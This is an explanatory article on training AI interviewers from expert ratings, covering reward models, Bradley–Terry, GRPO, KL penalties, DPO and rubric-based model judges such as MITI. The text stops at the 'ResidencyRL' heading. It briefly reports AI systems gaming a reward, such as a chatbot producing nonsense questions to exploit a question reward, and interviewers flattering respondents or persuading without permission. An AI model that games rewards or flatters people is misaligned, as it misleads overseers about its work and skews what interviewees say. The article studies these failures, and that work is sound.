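# Training AI Interviewers on Expert Ratings of Their Recorded Replies

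## What an AI interviewer does and how experts come to rate it

An AI interviewer is a program that asks a person questions and uses the answers to choose what to ask next. Most current ones run on a large language model, the kind of system behind general chatbots, and follow an interview guide, a list of topics that a researcher or clinician writes beforehand. The program keeps a transcript, so people trained in interviewing can read and rate its replies afterwards. A developer can then turn the ratings into a score and train the program to increase it.

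A team can use expert judgement by training the interviewer on ratings, by writing the experts' standard down as scored criteria for a language model to apply, or by redesigning the interviewer around the experts' criticisms without any training. The choice depends on whether experts agree with one another, whether their standard stays fixed, whether training an interviewer to get higher ratings makes it better at interviewing, and whether a single rated reply provides enough information about the interview it came from.

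Much of the published work concerns research interviews. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists market research, public polling and social science among the fields that use AI interviewers, chiefly to cut costs and reach more people. Anthropic reports that its tool has interviewed almost 81,000 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. Its Claude model drafts the interview guide, researchers revise it, and Claude then holds the conversations and sorts the answers into themes for the researchers to check. *AInterviewer* (2026) describes a platform for designing and distributing such studies. It calls its pilot results promising but says they do not show that AI can replace expert human interviewers.

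In medicine, the interviewer takes a clinical history by asking about symptoms and past illness before any diagnosis. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) followed 100 adult patients who gave their history to the AI system AMIE by text chat up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for changing a habit and avoids arguing for the change. Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a health coach on this method in *The anatomy of a personal health agent*. Job interviews were an early use, and *If I Hear You Correctly* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) cites chatbots that interviewed job candidates, students and market-research participants. In a requirements interview, a software team asks future users what a program has to do. Ivey and colleagues write that their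 method of testing interviewers could next be applied to these interviews and to psychiatric intake.

### Why a good question is hard to reward

A booking assistant succeeds when the user gets the booking, but an AI interviewer has its own task, which is to elicit information. Xiao and colleagues point out that it may have to do this with people who dodge the question or type gibberish. An interviewee's enjoyment of the conversation is therefore weak evidence that the interview went well.

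The rules of interviewing also conflict with ordinary conversational manners. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) gave their human and AI interviewers the same instructions from the methods literature, including to ask one question at a time, refrain from judgement and avoid leading questions. Language models have difficulty following some of these rules. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2024) told a model to take no position on respondents' answers, but it still told one of them, "Your definition of politics is quite insightful." Though polite, the remark shows the respondent what kind of answer the interviewer likes.

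Descriptive Experience Sampling requires even more restraint from the interviewer. A beeper sounds at random moments of the day, the participant notes what they were experiencing just then, and a trained interviewer later asks about that one moment. In *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale*, Carmon, Bersch and colleagues (2026) built an AI interviewer based on this method. Its instructions forbid generic praise and confirming the participant's own interpretations, partly to counter sycophancy, the tendency of language models to please people by agreeing with them and praising them. Its questions may not presuppose that the participant was feeling, thinking or seeing anything in particular. It must treat "I don't know" as information and not override it.

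A question's value depends on what the interviewee says afterward, sometimes several turns later. One measure that Ivey and colleagues use multiplies each answer's relevance by its length and adds up the products over the whole interview, so a high total can't be credited to any particular question. A question's value also depends on what came before it. One of their participants complained, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question", and a rater who saw only the sixth time would have found little wrong with it.

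There is no single standard for all interviews, so an expert's rating reflects the standard of a particular method. Many traditions treat leading questions as a fault, but Ivey and colleagues note that some interviewing styles use them on purpose. They therefore treat their counts of interviewer behaviour as descriptions rather than scores.

One example shows these difficulties together. A participant in Descriptive Experience Sampling says, "I was thinking about my brother." Carmon and colleagues use this sentence to illustrate a report that sounds informative but contains no concrete detail yet. The replies and scores here are made up. Reply A is "That's a lovely thing to share. What is he like, and when did you last see him?" Reply B is "What, if anything, was there at the moment the beep sounded?" An expert gives A 2 out of 5 because it praises the participant, asks two questions at once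 and moves away from the moment of the beep. B gets 4 out of 5 because it asks one open question about that moment and offers no approval. A is friendlier, and plenty of interviewees might prefer it. Whether B was worth asking depends on the participant's answer, which could be a remembered phrase, a picture of the brother's face, or nothing.

### The loop from recording to reward

The *policy* is the model being trained, which gives each possible reply a probability. After the remark about the brother, an untrained policy might make replies like A likely and replies like B rare. The *reward* is a number given to a reply, and training adjusts the policy so that replies with a higher reward become more probable. The *reward model* is a second model, trained on the human judgements to predict how experts would judge a reply they have never seen. Developers want one because training can involve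 far more replies than any panel of experts could read.

The loop itself has five steps.

1. The interviewer talks with real or simulated people, and the developer stores each reply together with the conversation before it.
2. The developer chooses which replies to have rated. A random draw is the usual safe choice. Ivey and colleagues cut transcripts into ten-turn excerpts and gave their experts 100 of them, half from interviews with people and half from simulations. A developer who picks out suspicious replies learns more about failures per hour of expert time, but loses sight of how common the failures are.
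3. Experts read each reply in its context and judge it. In the example, this is where A gets its 2 and B its 4.
4. The developer turns the judgements into a reward, by equations that differ from method to method. If several experts rated the same reply, their scores first have to become one, for instance by taking the median. Usually a reward model then learns from the result.
5. Training raises the probability of replies with a high reward, and the changed interviewer goes out to record new conversations.

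Repeating the process from the beginning matters because the trained policy produces fewer replies like A and more replies of kinds that were rare or absent in the first recordings. The experts have not judged these new replies, so the reward model can only extrapolate to them.

### What the expert writes down

Raters can quickly give each reply a score on a scale, such as the 2 and the 4, once they have learned what the numbers mean, but learning that takes more work. For *USR* (2020), a study of how to evaluate dialogue systems, six dialogue researchers first rated a trial batch of 30 responses. Before the full round of rating, they measured their agreement, met to discuss it and rewrote the instructions, in one case replacing a two-point scale with a three-point one.

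An expert can choose the better of two replies instead of scoring one on a scale. Each judgement then requires two readings, and someone has to generate the second reply because the real conversation contained only one. The choice also doesn't show how much better the preferred reply is, or whether either reply is any good. Heydari and colleagues asked their coaching experts for both kinds of judgement. The experts scored whole transcripts on rating instruments and also stated which of two systems they preferred.

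A behaviour code records whether a listed behaviour occurred. Reply A would get a code for praise and another for the double question, and reply B would get neither. In a study by Wuttke and colleagues, two research assistants checked every interviewer turn in five AI-led and six human-led interviews and marked breaches of the interviewing guidelines. The totals were close, at 72 per AI interview and 64 per human one, but the types of breach differed. The AI interviewer accounted for 88 percent of the failures to follow up a surprising or unclear answer, while the human interviewers, who were students, accounted for 94 percent of the failures in active listening, meaning that they did not restate what the respondent had said. With so few interviews the percentages are rough, but a single overall score would have hidden the difference. Behaviour coding requires someone to check every turn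 against the whole list, and a reply that breaks no rule can still fail to ask anything useful.

Written comments take the expert longest, but they are the only form of judgement that includes a reason. A designer who reads "You have left the moment of the beep" can see what to repair in reply A, which the score of 2 alone does not show. Because a comment contains no number, a person or a model has to interpret it before it can serve as a reward. Carmon and colleagues did not need this step. Russell Hurlburt, who originated Descriptive Experience Sampling, reviewed their interviewer's transcripts at several stages, and the team used his feedback to correct the design directly.

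### Experts, crowd workers and interviewees

An expert rater of interviews is someone trained in the kind of interviewing being rated. Crowd workers, whom researchers hire by the task through online platforms, are cheaper and more plentiful. *USR* gives three reasons for not using them: the instructions were long, the raters had to meet and discuss a trial round, and many ratings from a few people make each rater's personal leanings visible. All three apply at least as strongly to interviewing, where the rater also has to know the method. Expert rating takes a lot of time. Ivey and colleagues used three experts with experience of qualitative research, who each made six judgements on each of those 100 excerpts, or 1,800 in total. Heydari and colleagues report 699 hours of expert work to evaluate their whole health system, of which the coach was one part.

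Interviewees can also rate an interview, and only they can report their own experience of it. Their ratings can differ from the experts'. Heydari and colleagues had 31 people talk to both the health coach and a plainer version of the same underlying model, and three health experts then rated the transcripts. Both groups favoured the coach, but its relative advantage was about 10 percent in the experts' ratings and 3.5 percent in the users'. Experts chose the coach as better at empowering the user 69.9 percent of the time, and users did so 48.4 percent of the time.

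When experts and users disagree, the experts may be the ones missing something. Ivey and colleagues found that people who disliked a question tended not to tell the interviewer, and instead used a report button or left a note in the survey afterwards. An expert with only the transcript would have seen little sign of their discomfort. Sometimes experts and users agree. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that gathers clinical context before an appointment. The agent did better than the control both with clinicians who did not know which system they were judging and in the patients' own reports.

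### Expert judges before language models

Developers now have experts score recorded conversations with language models, but the practice is older than these models. *Metrics for Evaluating Dialogue Strategies in a Spoken Language System*, from the 1990s, describes trials of a telephone system for railway information in which two experts evaluated the dialogue logs and the test subjects filled in a questionnaire. Questionnaires were workable with recruited subjects, but much less so with members of the public who had called to ask about a train.

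Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013) point out in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that callers would have to press a button or speak a score to rate every exchange. This would make calls longer and more expensive, and most callers only want their information. An expert can instead listen to the recording later. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) defines the resulting measure, Interaction Quality, as the median of several experts' ratings at each exchange. To see whether it could replace callers' own ratings, Ultes and colleagues compared the two on 128 laboratory calls by 38 users, 2,897 exchanges in all. Agreement was moderate (a weighted kappa of 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the rank correlation was 0.66. They recommended expert ratings in general.

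Their "experts" were advanced students of computer science and engineering who were told to rate each call from the caller's point of view. "Expert" therefore had a weaker meaning here than it does for a clinician or a trained interviewer. The ratings were a convenient estimate of user satisfaction and were not claimed to represent a professional standard.

Ultes, Miehle and Minker (2017) trained dialogue policies in simulation using Interaction Quality as the reward, instead of the usual task success (whether the caller got the right information). Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues then applied the method to human callers in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*. Three experts had labelled 200 recorded calls to a bus information line, 4,885 turns in total, on a five-point scale. A classifier learned to predict these labels from signs such as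 failed speech recognition and repeated prompts. The reward was the classifier's estimate at the end of each call, minus a small penalty for every turn.

With paid callers looking for a restaurant, the policy trained on expert ratings completed as many tasks as one rewarded for success, and callers were slightly more satisfied with it. A third policy, rewarded according to callers' own satisfaction ratings, did about as well on tasks and a little better on satisfaction. Expert labels cost more each than success labels, but 200 calls were enough, whereas success estimators had typically needed 1,000. In simulations with poor speech recognition, the policy trained on expert ratings sometimes completed clearly fewer tasks, for example 66 percent against 79 percent in one hotel-search condition.

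This work covers most of the five-step loop, but the experts labelled their calls only once and never saw what the trained policies said. Its reward and rating method also suit restaurant calls but not interviews. Someone who wants a restaurant is better off with a short call, so it makes sense to penalise every turn and to have raters imagine being the caller. In an interview, the same reward would push the interviewer to finish early, and a rater who imagined being the participant with the brother might well give reply A the higher score.

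## Learning a reward from expert preferences

The experts who rated the bus-line calls gave each exchange a number, and a classifier learned to predict it. Developers who train language models on human judgement more often ask people which of two replies is better. Someone who has conducted hundreds of interviews can often see quickly that reply B is better than reply A, but would struggle to write a rule that picks the better reply in every conversation. If so, a developer does better to collect many such choices and train a model to learn what they have in common.

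*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach for clinical counselling and creative writing. It argues that a written list of criteria rewards only what its writers thought of, while a reward model trained on preferences can pick up qualities that are hard to write down and faults that are hard to list. This applies to interviewing too, because an expert who prefers reply B may be responding to the words "if anything", the absence of a compliment and the point the conversation has reached, without knowing how much each one counted. Carmon and colleagues call the expert judgement behind Descriptive Experience Sampling "previously tacit", even though they could consult the method's originator.

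Nobody can read what a reward model has learned, so a preference the experts never meant to teach may go unnoticed until the interviewer acts on it.

### From scores to pairs

In the brother example, one expert gave reply A a 2 and reply B a 4. A developer can store this as a pair, with B marked as preferred and A as rejected. Both scores should come from the same rater, because a 3 from a severe rater may indicate a better reply than a 4 from a lenient one. Both replies should also answer the same remark. "Can you say more?" might deserve a 4 early in an interview and a 2 the sixth time it is asked, so if the replies come from different contexts, the difference in their scores may partly reflect timing.

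If an expert gives four replies to one remark scores of 5, 4, 2 and 2, the replies form six pairs, and five remain after the developer drops the tie. The developer can also require a minimum gap between scores, because a one-point difference may be noise. A minimum gap of two points would leave four pairs here.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Grounded in Reality* that pairwise comparisons distinguish a good question from an excellent one less finely than graded scores do. However, a rater who consistently scores a point too low doesn't distort the comparisons, because the missing point cancels out in each one.

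### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward model reads a context and a reply and returns one number. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, build theirs in a common way, by giving a language model a final layer that outputs a number in place of words. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these numbers to the experts' choices:

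P(B preferred to A) = σ(r_B − r_A)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two replies, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. Suppose a partly trained reward model assigns a reward of 1.2 to reply B and 0.2 to reply A. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that an expert prefers B is 0.73.

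Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns a high probability to the choices the experts actually made. It does this by reducing a loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

When the model gives the expert's choice a probability of 0.73, the loss is 0.31. If the two rewards were swapped, the probability would be only 0.27 and the loss would be 1.31. Training adjusts the rewards for each pair in proportion to one minus this probability, so the pairs that the model gets wrong change it most.

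The formula uses only the difference between the rewards. Adding 10 to both would leave the probability at 0.73, so a reward of 1.2 does not by itself mean that a reply is good. The rewards can also drift up or down together during training. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026), which trains a model for emotional support, adds a second term to the loss to stop this.

The size of the reward difference reflects how consistently experts prefer one reply, which isn't the same as how much better that reply is. If seven experts in ten prefer B, the loss is lowest when B's reward is 0.85 higher than A's, because σ(0.85) is about 0.7. If all ten prefer B, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. A small improvement that every expert notices can therefore lead to a larger reward difference than a big improvement that experts disagree about.

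### Changing the interviewer

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a standard way to use a trained reward model. The policy generates several replies to the same remark, the reward model scores them, and each reply's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average. For example, suppose four replies to the remark about the brother have an average reward of 0.4. Each reply's advantage is then its reward minus 0.4.

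| Reply | Reward | Advantage | Probability after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What, if anything, was there at the moment the beep sounded?" (B) | 1.2 | 0.8 | rises most |
| "Can you say more about that moment?" | 0.6 | 0.2 | rises a little |
| "That's a lovely thing to share. What is he like, and when did you last see him?" (A) | 0.2 | −0.2 | falls a little |
| "So you were missing him?" | −0.4 | −0.8 | falls most |

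Reply A becomes less likely even though its reward is positive, because the update depends only on how a reply's reward compares with those of its group. As weaker replies become rarer, the group's average reward rises, and the second reply may eventually fall below it too. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method, trains a separate model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO estimates it from the group instead, which Wei and colleagues consider more stable and simpler.

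The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Wei and colleagues value this step because it adapts the training signal to the spread of quality in each group. Baldo and colleagues leave it out, as does *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), which trains a customer-support agent. When the reward model is imprecise, the division can amplify noise. If four replies receive rewards of 0.41, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.39, the differences may be only noise, but dividing by the standard deviation raises the largest advantage from 0.01 to about 1.4. Without the division, such a group barely changes the policy, and a group with identical rewards does not change it at all.

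Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model for 200 steps, with 32 contexts per step and 16 replies to each context, for a total of 102,400 replies. An expert who read one a minute would need about 1,700 hours to read them all.

The update also requires a reward model to rank a whole group of replies, which is harder than choosing between two. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRMB*, tested reward models on both pairs and larger groups of replies in cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on a client's thoughts and habits. They took 118 real and simulated cases of six sessions each and treated the original counsellor's line as the right answer. For the wrong answers, they had language models write replies with subtle faults drawn from clients' reports of bad therapy. The best model overall picked the counsellor's line in 86 percent of pairs and 67 percent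 of groups of five.

Three licensed practitioners reviewed 200 of the pairs and chose the counsellor's reply in 86, 92 and 94 percent of them, so the right answers were mostly defensible. The test may still overstate the reward models' accuracy, because language models wrote all the faulty replies and a reward model could sometimes distinguish them by style without detecting the fault.

### Staying near the starting model

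Because a reward model can only extrapolate to replies unlike those the experts judged, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

training goal = average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one, averaged over the replies the policy now produces. If the starting model gave a reply like B a probability of 0.01 and the policy now gives it 0.20, the logarithm is 3.0. With β at 0.1, this lowers that reply's reward by 0.30. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) sets β to 0.02, which would lower it by 0.06.

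β decides how much the experts' preferences can change the interviewer. The policy that best meets this goal gives each reply its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that the starting model produces reply A twenty times as often as reply B, and that B's reward is higher by 1.0. With β at 0.5, the odds of B against A improve by a factor of 7.4, which still leaves A almost three times as likely. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and A all but disappears.

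This trade is awkward for an interviewer because the starting model is usually a general chatbot, whose habits include the praise and double questions that interviewing experts object to. A strong penalty preserves those habits along with the model's fluent language. *SpeakRL* (2025) trains a model to ask clarifying questions and drops the penalty so that the model can adapt more freely. It reports stable training and faster convergence, but it rewards the model for a set output format and suitable clarification, which is a narrower target than an expert's overall judgement. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) keeps the penalty but updates the reference model after every pass through the training data, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes without setting a fixed limit on how far it can move from the starting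 model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, removes the reward model from the procedure. Reading the formula for the best policy backwards, a reply's reward equals β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a constant that is the same for every reply to that remark. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the constant cancels. With π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, the loss becomes

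loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(B)/π₀(B)) − log(π(A)/π₀(A))])

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of the rewards. At the start, π and π₀ are equal, so every pair has a loss of 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63 if training doubles the probability of B and halves that of A.

DPO needs only the pairs and a copy of the starting model. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses it to train a research agent without generating new attempts at each task during training. However, the policy learns only from the replies in the pairs. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarises a theoretical result that methods like DPO need pairs covering the whole range of possible replies, while methods that generate new replies during training can work with partial coverage.

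### What a recording leaves out

A recording shows what an earlier policy said and how the participant answered. If the policy chose reply A, an expert can still compare A with a newly written reply B, but the recording doesn't show how the participant would have answered B or how the conversation would have continued.

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) tried to train a chatbot on stored conversations alone. They put more than 40 chatbots online, collected 46,061 pairs of user message and reply, and kept 45,179 after removing profanity and invalid input. Most of the rewards measured properties of the text, such as laughter or positive sentiment in the user's answer. One version used the votes users cast on individual replies.

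Jaques and colleagues used a training method that estimated the future reward of each possible next word. Because the recordings were fixed, the method could not correct an overestimate by trying the word. A plain version of the method exploited a reward for asking questions by producing nonsense such as "where did you say to me?" To counter this, they added a KL penalty for diverging from a pretrained language model. They also made several estimates of each future reward and used the lowest.

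They then had 80 new people talk to the chatbots and rate them on five seven-point scales. In a comparison of training methods, the better of two versions with the KL penalty scored 12.2, against 8.7 for the plain method and 10.2 for an existing offline method. Other versions with the penalty, each trained on a single kind of reward, scored as high as 15.5. The language model without any of this training scored higher than all of them, at 16.0. The trained chatbots repeated themselves more, which the researchers suggest may be because the small dataset had narrowed them to a few kinds of exchange that once earned a high reward. The version trained on votes scored 14.5 and attracted no more votes than the others, because users had voted too rarely to provide a good signal, and expert ratings would usually be even scarcer.

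In current methods, the recording supplies the context, the policy writes new replies to it, and a reward model scores them. This removes the need to estimate the value of a reply from old data, but the interviewer's earlier turns still come from someone other than the policy.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how small differences between the trained policy and the recorded speaker accumulate over a conversation. Suppose the two differ by a small amount ε at each turn, and each difference alters the history for every later turn. The upper limit on the resulting change in total reward is proportional to 55ε for ten turns and 210ε for twenty, so doubling the length of the conversation nearly quadruples the limit. This is a worst case, and many interviewees would steer the conversation back. The mechanism is still plausible in interviews,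 because one compliment can lead a participant to offer more of what the interviewer praised. The interviewer then has to respond to a history unlike any in its training recordings.

Wang and colleagues let the policy hold whole conversations with a simulated user, so that it has to deal with the consequences of its own turns. *MIMESIS* (2026) also trains agents in repeated conversations with a simulator. Wang and colleagues found that interactive training did better than training on fixed contexts, but it introduced a new source of error because an ordinary language model playing the user was too agreeable. It accepted wrong answers and gave information away too early. Fine-tuning the simulator on real users' turns improved results further. An interviewer would face the same problem if a simulated participant answered every question fully, because reply A would then seem to work as well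 as reply B.

Wei and colleagues avoid simulators by using what comes after each turn in 2,000 recorded dialogues between pharmacists and patients. For each turn, a language model lists the important information that the pharmacist went on to obtain. A new question scores 1 if it precisely targets an item on the list, 0.5 if it is relevant but imprecise, and 0 otherwise. The policy must also decide whether to continue or stop, and even a good question scores 0 if that decision is wrong. Besides the recorded dialogues, experts supply a small set of scores, and the developers tune the scoring model's instructions to match them.

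A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way asked precisely targeted questions more than three times as often as before, and ended conversations correctly over 92 percent of the time. The method suits a pharmacist who has to establish a set of facts. It would suit an exploratory interview less well, because the list contains only what the recorded expert found out. A question that could have revealed something new would get little or no credit.

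Developers who prefer DPO can generate new pairs as training proceeds. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to do so. With enough samples, each update brings the policy closer to the target, so its next replies cover good behaviour better and the next update makes a smaller error. This method needs a judge throughout training, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reduces that need by generating a batch of pairs before training starts. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) suggests that new replies mainly help on tasks with right or wrong answers and probably add little on open-ended ones. Interviewing is open-ended, so on this view old recordings might work almost as well as new replies.

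### PsyCoPref: preferences for counselling replies

The counselling experiments of Zhang and colleagues suggest the opposite. Their dataset, PsyCoPref, starts from 26,483 short accounts of a personal problem, which they call client speeches. For each speech, four language models drawn from a pool of 20 each wrote a reply as a therapist. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles, including empathy, clarity, encouraging the client to explore their own thoughts, and sensitivity to how ready the client is to change. Experts in social work and psychiatry had helped write the principles. The researchers paired replies by their average score across the seven principles and kept only pairs with a gap of at least one point, which left 34,329 pairs for training and 2,324 for testing.

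Two reward models trained on these pairs ordered about 98 percent of the test pairs correctly, compared with 87 percent for the best of three leading general reward models. GPT-4o had also labelled the test pairs, and the researchers had removed the close calls, so the 98 percent figure shows only that a small model can reproduce GPT-4o's scoring when the difference is clear.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a counsellor with DPO and had GPT-4o compare the counsellor's replies with GPT-4o's own. The eight-billion-parameter model won 29 percent of comparisons before training and 73 percent after it. In a second version, the current model wrote eight replies to each speech, the reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies became a new training pair. After several rounds, the model won 87 percent of comparisons.

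Some of the gain came from longer replies. When the researchers told the model to keep to the length of GPT-4o's replies, the 87 percent fell to 77, still far above the untrained model's 19. In a separate comparison with matched settings, training on the model's own new replies was steadier than training on the stored pairs, and it clearly worked better for the smaller of the two models. That is evidence against the proposal in *SIMPLEMIX*, though it comes from one dataset with a model as judge.

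Two professional psychotherapists labelled 200 of the dataset's pairs themselves. One agreed with the existing label on 184 pairs and the other on 170. They also compared 200 pairs of replies from the trained counsellor and GPT-4o. Overall they preferred the trained counsellor, and their judgments matched GPT-4o's in 82.5 percent of cases. These results make it unlikely that the labels are arbitrary.

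However, GPT-4o produced all the labels that trained the reward model. Experts contributed the principles beforehand, and the psychotherapists checked a sample of the labels afterwards. The reward model therefore learned how GPT-4o applied seven written principles. It was not trained on experts' own choices, which, in the original argument, contain something that their written principles leave out.

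Cost is the likely reason. Each psychotherapist received $1,500, about 25 hours' pay at roughly $60 an hour, for judging the two sets of pairs and scoring 100 single replies. At that pace, one psychotherapist would need over 2,000 hours to label the training pairs.

The counselling standard would also need changing before anyone used it for research interviews. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trained counsellor's advantage over GPT-4o with a reply that tells a frightened client "It takes a lot of courage" to share such thoughts, then asks three questions. A counsellor may have good reasons for both, but both go against the interviewing rules that Guven and colleagues used. Each reply in the dataset also answers a single opening statement, so the pairs contain no evidence about how to follow up an answer.

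### Research interviewers

No published AI research interviewer appears to have been trained on experts' own ratings of its replies. Experts have influenced such interviewers in other ways. Carmon and colleagues revised their interviewer after expert review, and *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) uses written instructions to make its interviewer match question difficulty to what the participant seems to know.

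Work on counselling comes closer. Baldo and colleagues built their reward model from clinical psychologists' annotations. *MIThinker* (2026) applies GRPO to motivational interviewing, with rewards for correct format, appropriate counselling behaviour and sound reasoning. The reasoning reward comes from a model trained on general human preferences.

*LLMREI* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to conduct requirements interviews. It used 50 transcripts with the interviewers' mistakes labelled, and trained another version on only the ten best interviews. All the fine-tuned versions did worse than AI interviewers given only written instructions. These versions asked unclear questions, lost track of the interview's purpose and in one case switched to another language. The researchers partly blamed the transcripts, which were of loosely structured speech. Fifty transcripts is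 also very few, and the training taught the model to continue annotated conversations without rewarding one question over another. The result is a reason for caution about imitating recordings, but the study didn't test preference training for research interviewers.

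## Writing the experts' standard down as scored criteria

Experts can read a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with described score levels, whereas they can't read what a reward model has learned. If a criterion rewards praise, for example, they can cross it out before training starts.

A *model judge*, a language model that applies the rubric in place of a person, can also read thousands of complete interviews, and some faults show only over a whole interview. Because each criterion has its own score, the developer can see which skill is weak. If the interviewee is simulated, the developer can give the judge the interviewee's file so that it can check what the interviewer failed to find out, which an expert with only the transcript can't do.

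Developers don't always have to write the rubric themselves, because some kinds of interviewing already have one.

### The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code

Trainers and researchers use the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) to check how well a counsellor practises motivational interviewing. A coder divides the counsellor's turns into utterances and gives each utterance one of ten behaviour codes. One code is for questions, and two are for reflections, in which the counsellor restates what the client said. If a client says, "I should walk more, but I'm exhausted after work," then "You're tired in the evenings" is a simple reflection, because it adds almost nothing. "You'd like to be active again without losing the little rest you get" is a complex reflection, because it adds meaning.

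The other codes cover affirming the client, emphasising the client's autonomy, seeking collaboration, giving information, persuading with permission, persuading without it, and confronting. *GPTCoach* (Jörke, Vainio and colleagues, 2024) treats confrontation and persuasion without permission as inconsistent with the method, giving information as neutral, and the other seven codes as consistent.

The coder also gives the whole session global scores from 1 to 5 for broader qualities, such as empathy and how far the counsellor treats the client as a partner. These scores are overall judgements and can't be calculated by adding up the codes.

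Thresholds turn the behaviour counts into a standard. *MIThinker* lists five thresholds from MITI and its more detailed predecessor, the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), and compares them with recorded sessions by human counsellors.

| Measure | Proficient | Expert | Good human sessions | Poor human sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | over 1 | over 2 | 1.28 | 0.34 |
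| Open questions, as a share of questions | over 50% | over 70% | 52.1% | 16.2% |
| Complex reflections, as a share of reflections | over 40% | over 50% | 51.4% | 14.2% |
| Replies consistent with the method | over 80% | over 90% | 82.4% | 40.5% |
| Counsellor's share of the talking | under 60% | under 50% | 53.4% | 59.6% |

The measures separate good sessions from poor ones, but the expert level is demanding. Even the good sessions reach it only for complex reflections.

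MITI is also a standard only for motivational interviewing. In the example of the participant who was thinking about a brother, reply A praised the participant and asked two questions. A MITI coder might well record the praise as an affirmation. The two questions would count once, because coders remove duplicate codes within a turn. Both codes are consistent with motivational interviewing, so the coder would find no fault in a reply that an expert in Descriptive Experience Sampling scored 2 out of 5.

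### What human coders found in GPTCoach's replies

GPTCoach is a GPT-4 chatbot that helps people plan physical activity. Before each reply, it uses a separate prompt to select a strategy from motivational interviewing. Jörke and colleagues had 16 people talk to it and hired six trained MITI coders, three for each transcript.

GPTCoach scored well overall, with only 6.7 percent of the codes inconsistent with the method, all of them for persuasion without permission. But one experienced coder compared it to counsellors in training, who know the basic techniques but haven't mastered them. Across the three codings of each transcript, the coders recorded 684 questions and only 87 reflections, or about one reflection for every eight questions. Proficiency requires more than one reflection per question. GPTCoach's messages were also two to three times as long as its clients'. When clients spoke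 in favour of changing, it tended to encourage or advise them instead of drawing out more of their own reasons.

A threshold can hide this kind of weakness too. GPTCoach averaged fewer than two reflections per conversation, but 49 percent of them were complex, which is above the proficient level. A developer who rewarded only the share of complex reflections would have given it a good score.

The coders' counts agreed well on average, with an intraclass correlation of 0.79. This statistic estimates the share of variation in the counts that comes from differences between transcripts rather than between coders. The correlation was only 0.45 for emphasising autonomy, which the coders recorded six times. The coders had met to review their scores and recode passages on which they disagreed substantially, which may have raised these figures.

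To see what the extra prompts contributed, the most experienced coder judged 320 replies to simulated clients without knowing which system wrote them. Persuasion without permission appeared in 8.1 percent of GPTCoach's replies and 43.1 percent of replies from GPT-4 with only a general instruction.

### How closely model judges match the coders

Jörke and colleagues also had GPT-4 code the same material, using 19 strategies from MISC. GPT-4 classed 15.9 percent of GPTCoach's codes as inconsistent with motivational interviewing, more than twice the share the human coders found. GPTCoach did better than plain GPT-4 in both the model's coding and the human coder's, but the difference was smaller in the model's.

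| Codes inconsistent with the method | GPTCoach | Plain GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coder, using MITI | 3.5% | 17.1% | 13.6 points |
| Model judge, using MISC | 14.5% | 22.9% | 8.4 points |

The two sets of results match in the direction of the difference but not in the levels, so Jörke and colleagues are only partly right to call them highly analogous. The two codes define behaviours differently, which probably explains some of the gap. Overall percentages also can't show whether the judge and the coders objected to the same replies. On this evidence, a developer could use the judge to compare two interviewers, but has less reason to trust it on whether an interviewer has reached a fixed threshold.

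Automatic coding is still attractive because it is cheap. In *CAMI*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025) tested a counselling agent that infers how ready the client is to change and looks for topics that might motivate them. A small classifier proposed the five most likely MITI codes for each reply, and GPT-4o chose among them. This let them evaluate 190 simulated sessions for each counselling agent they compared.

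### ResidencyRL

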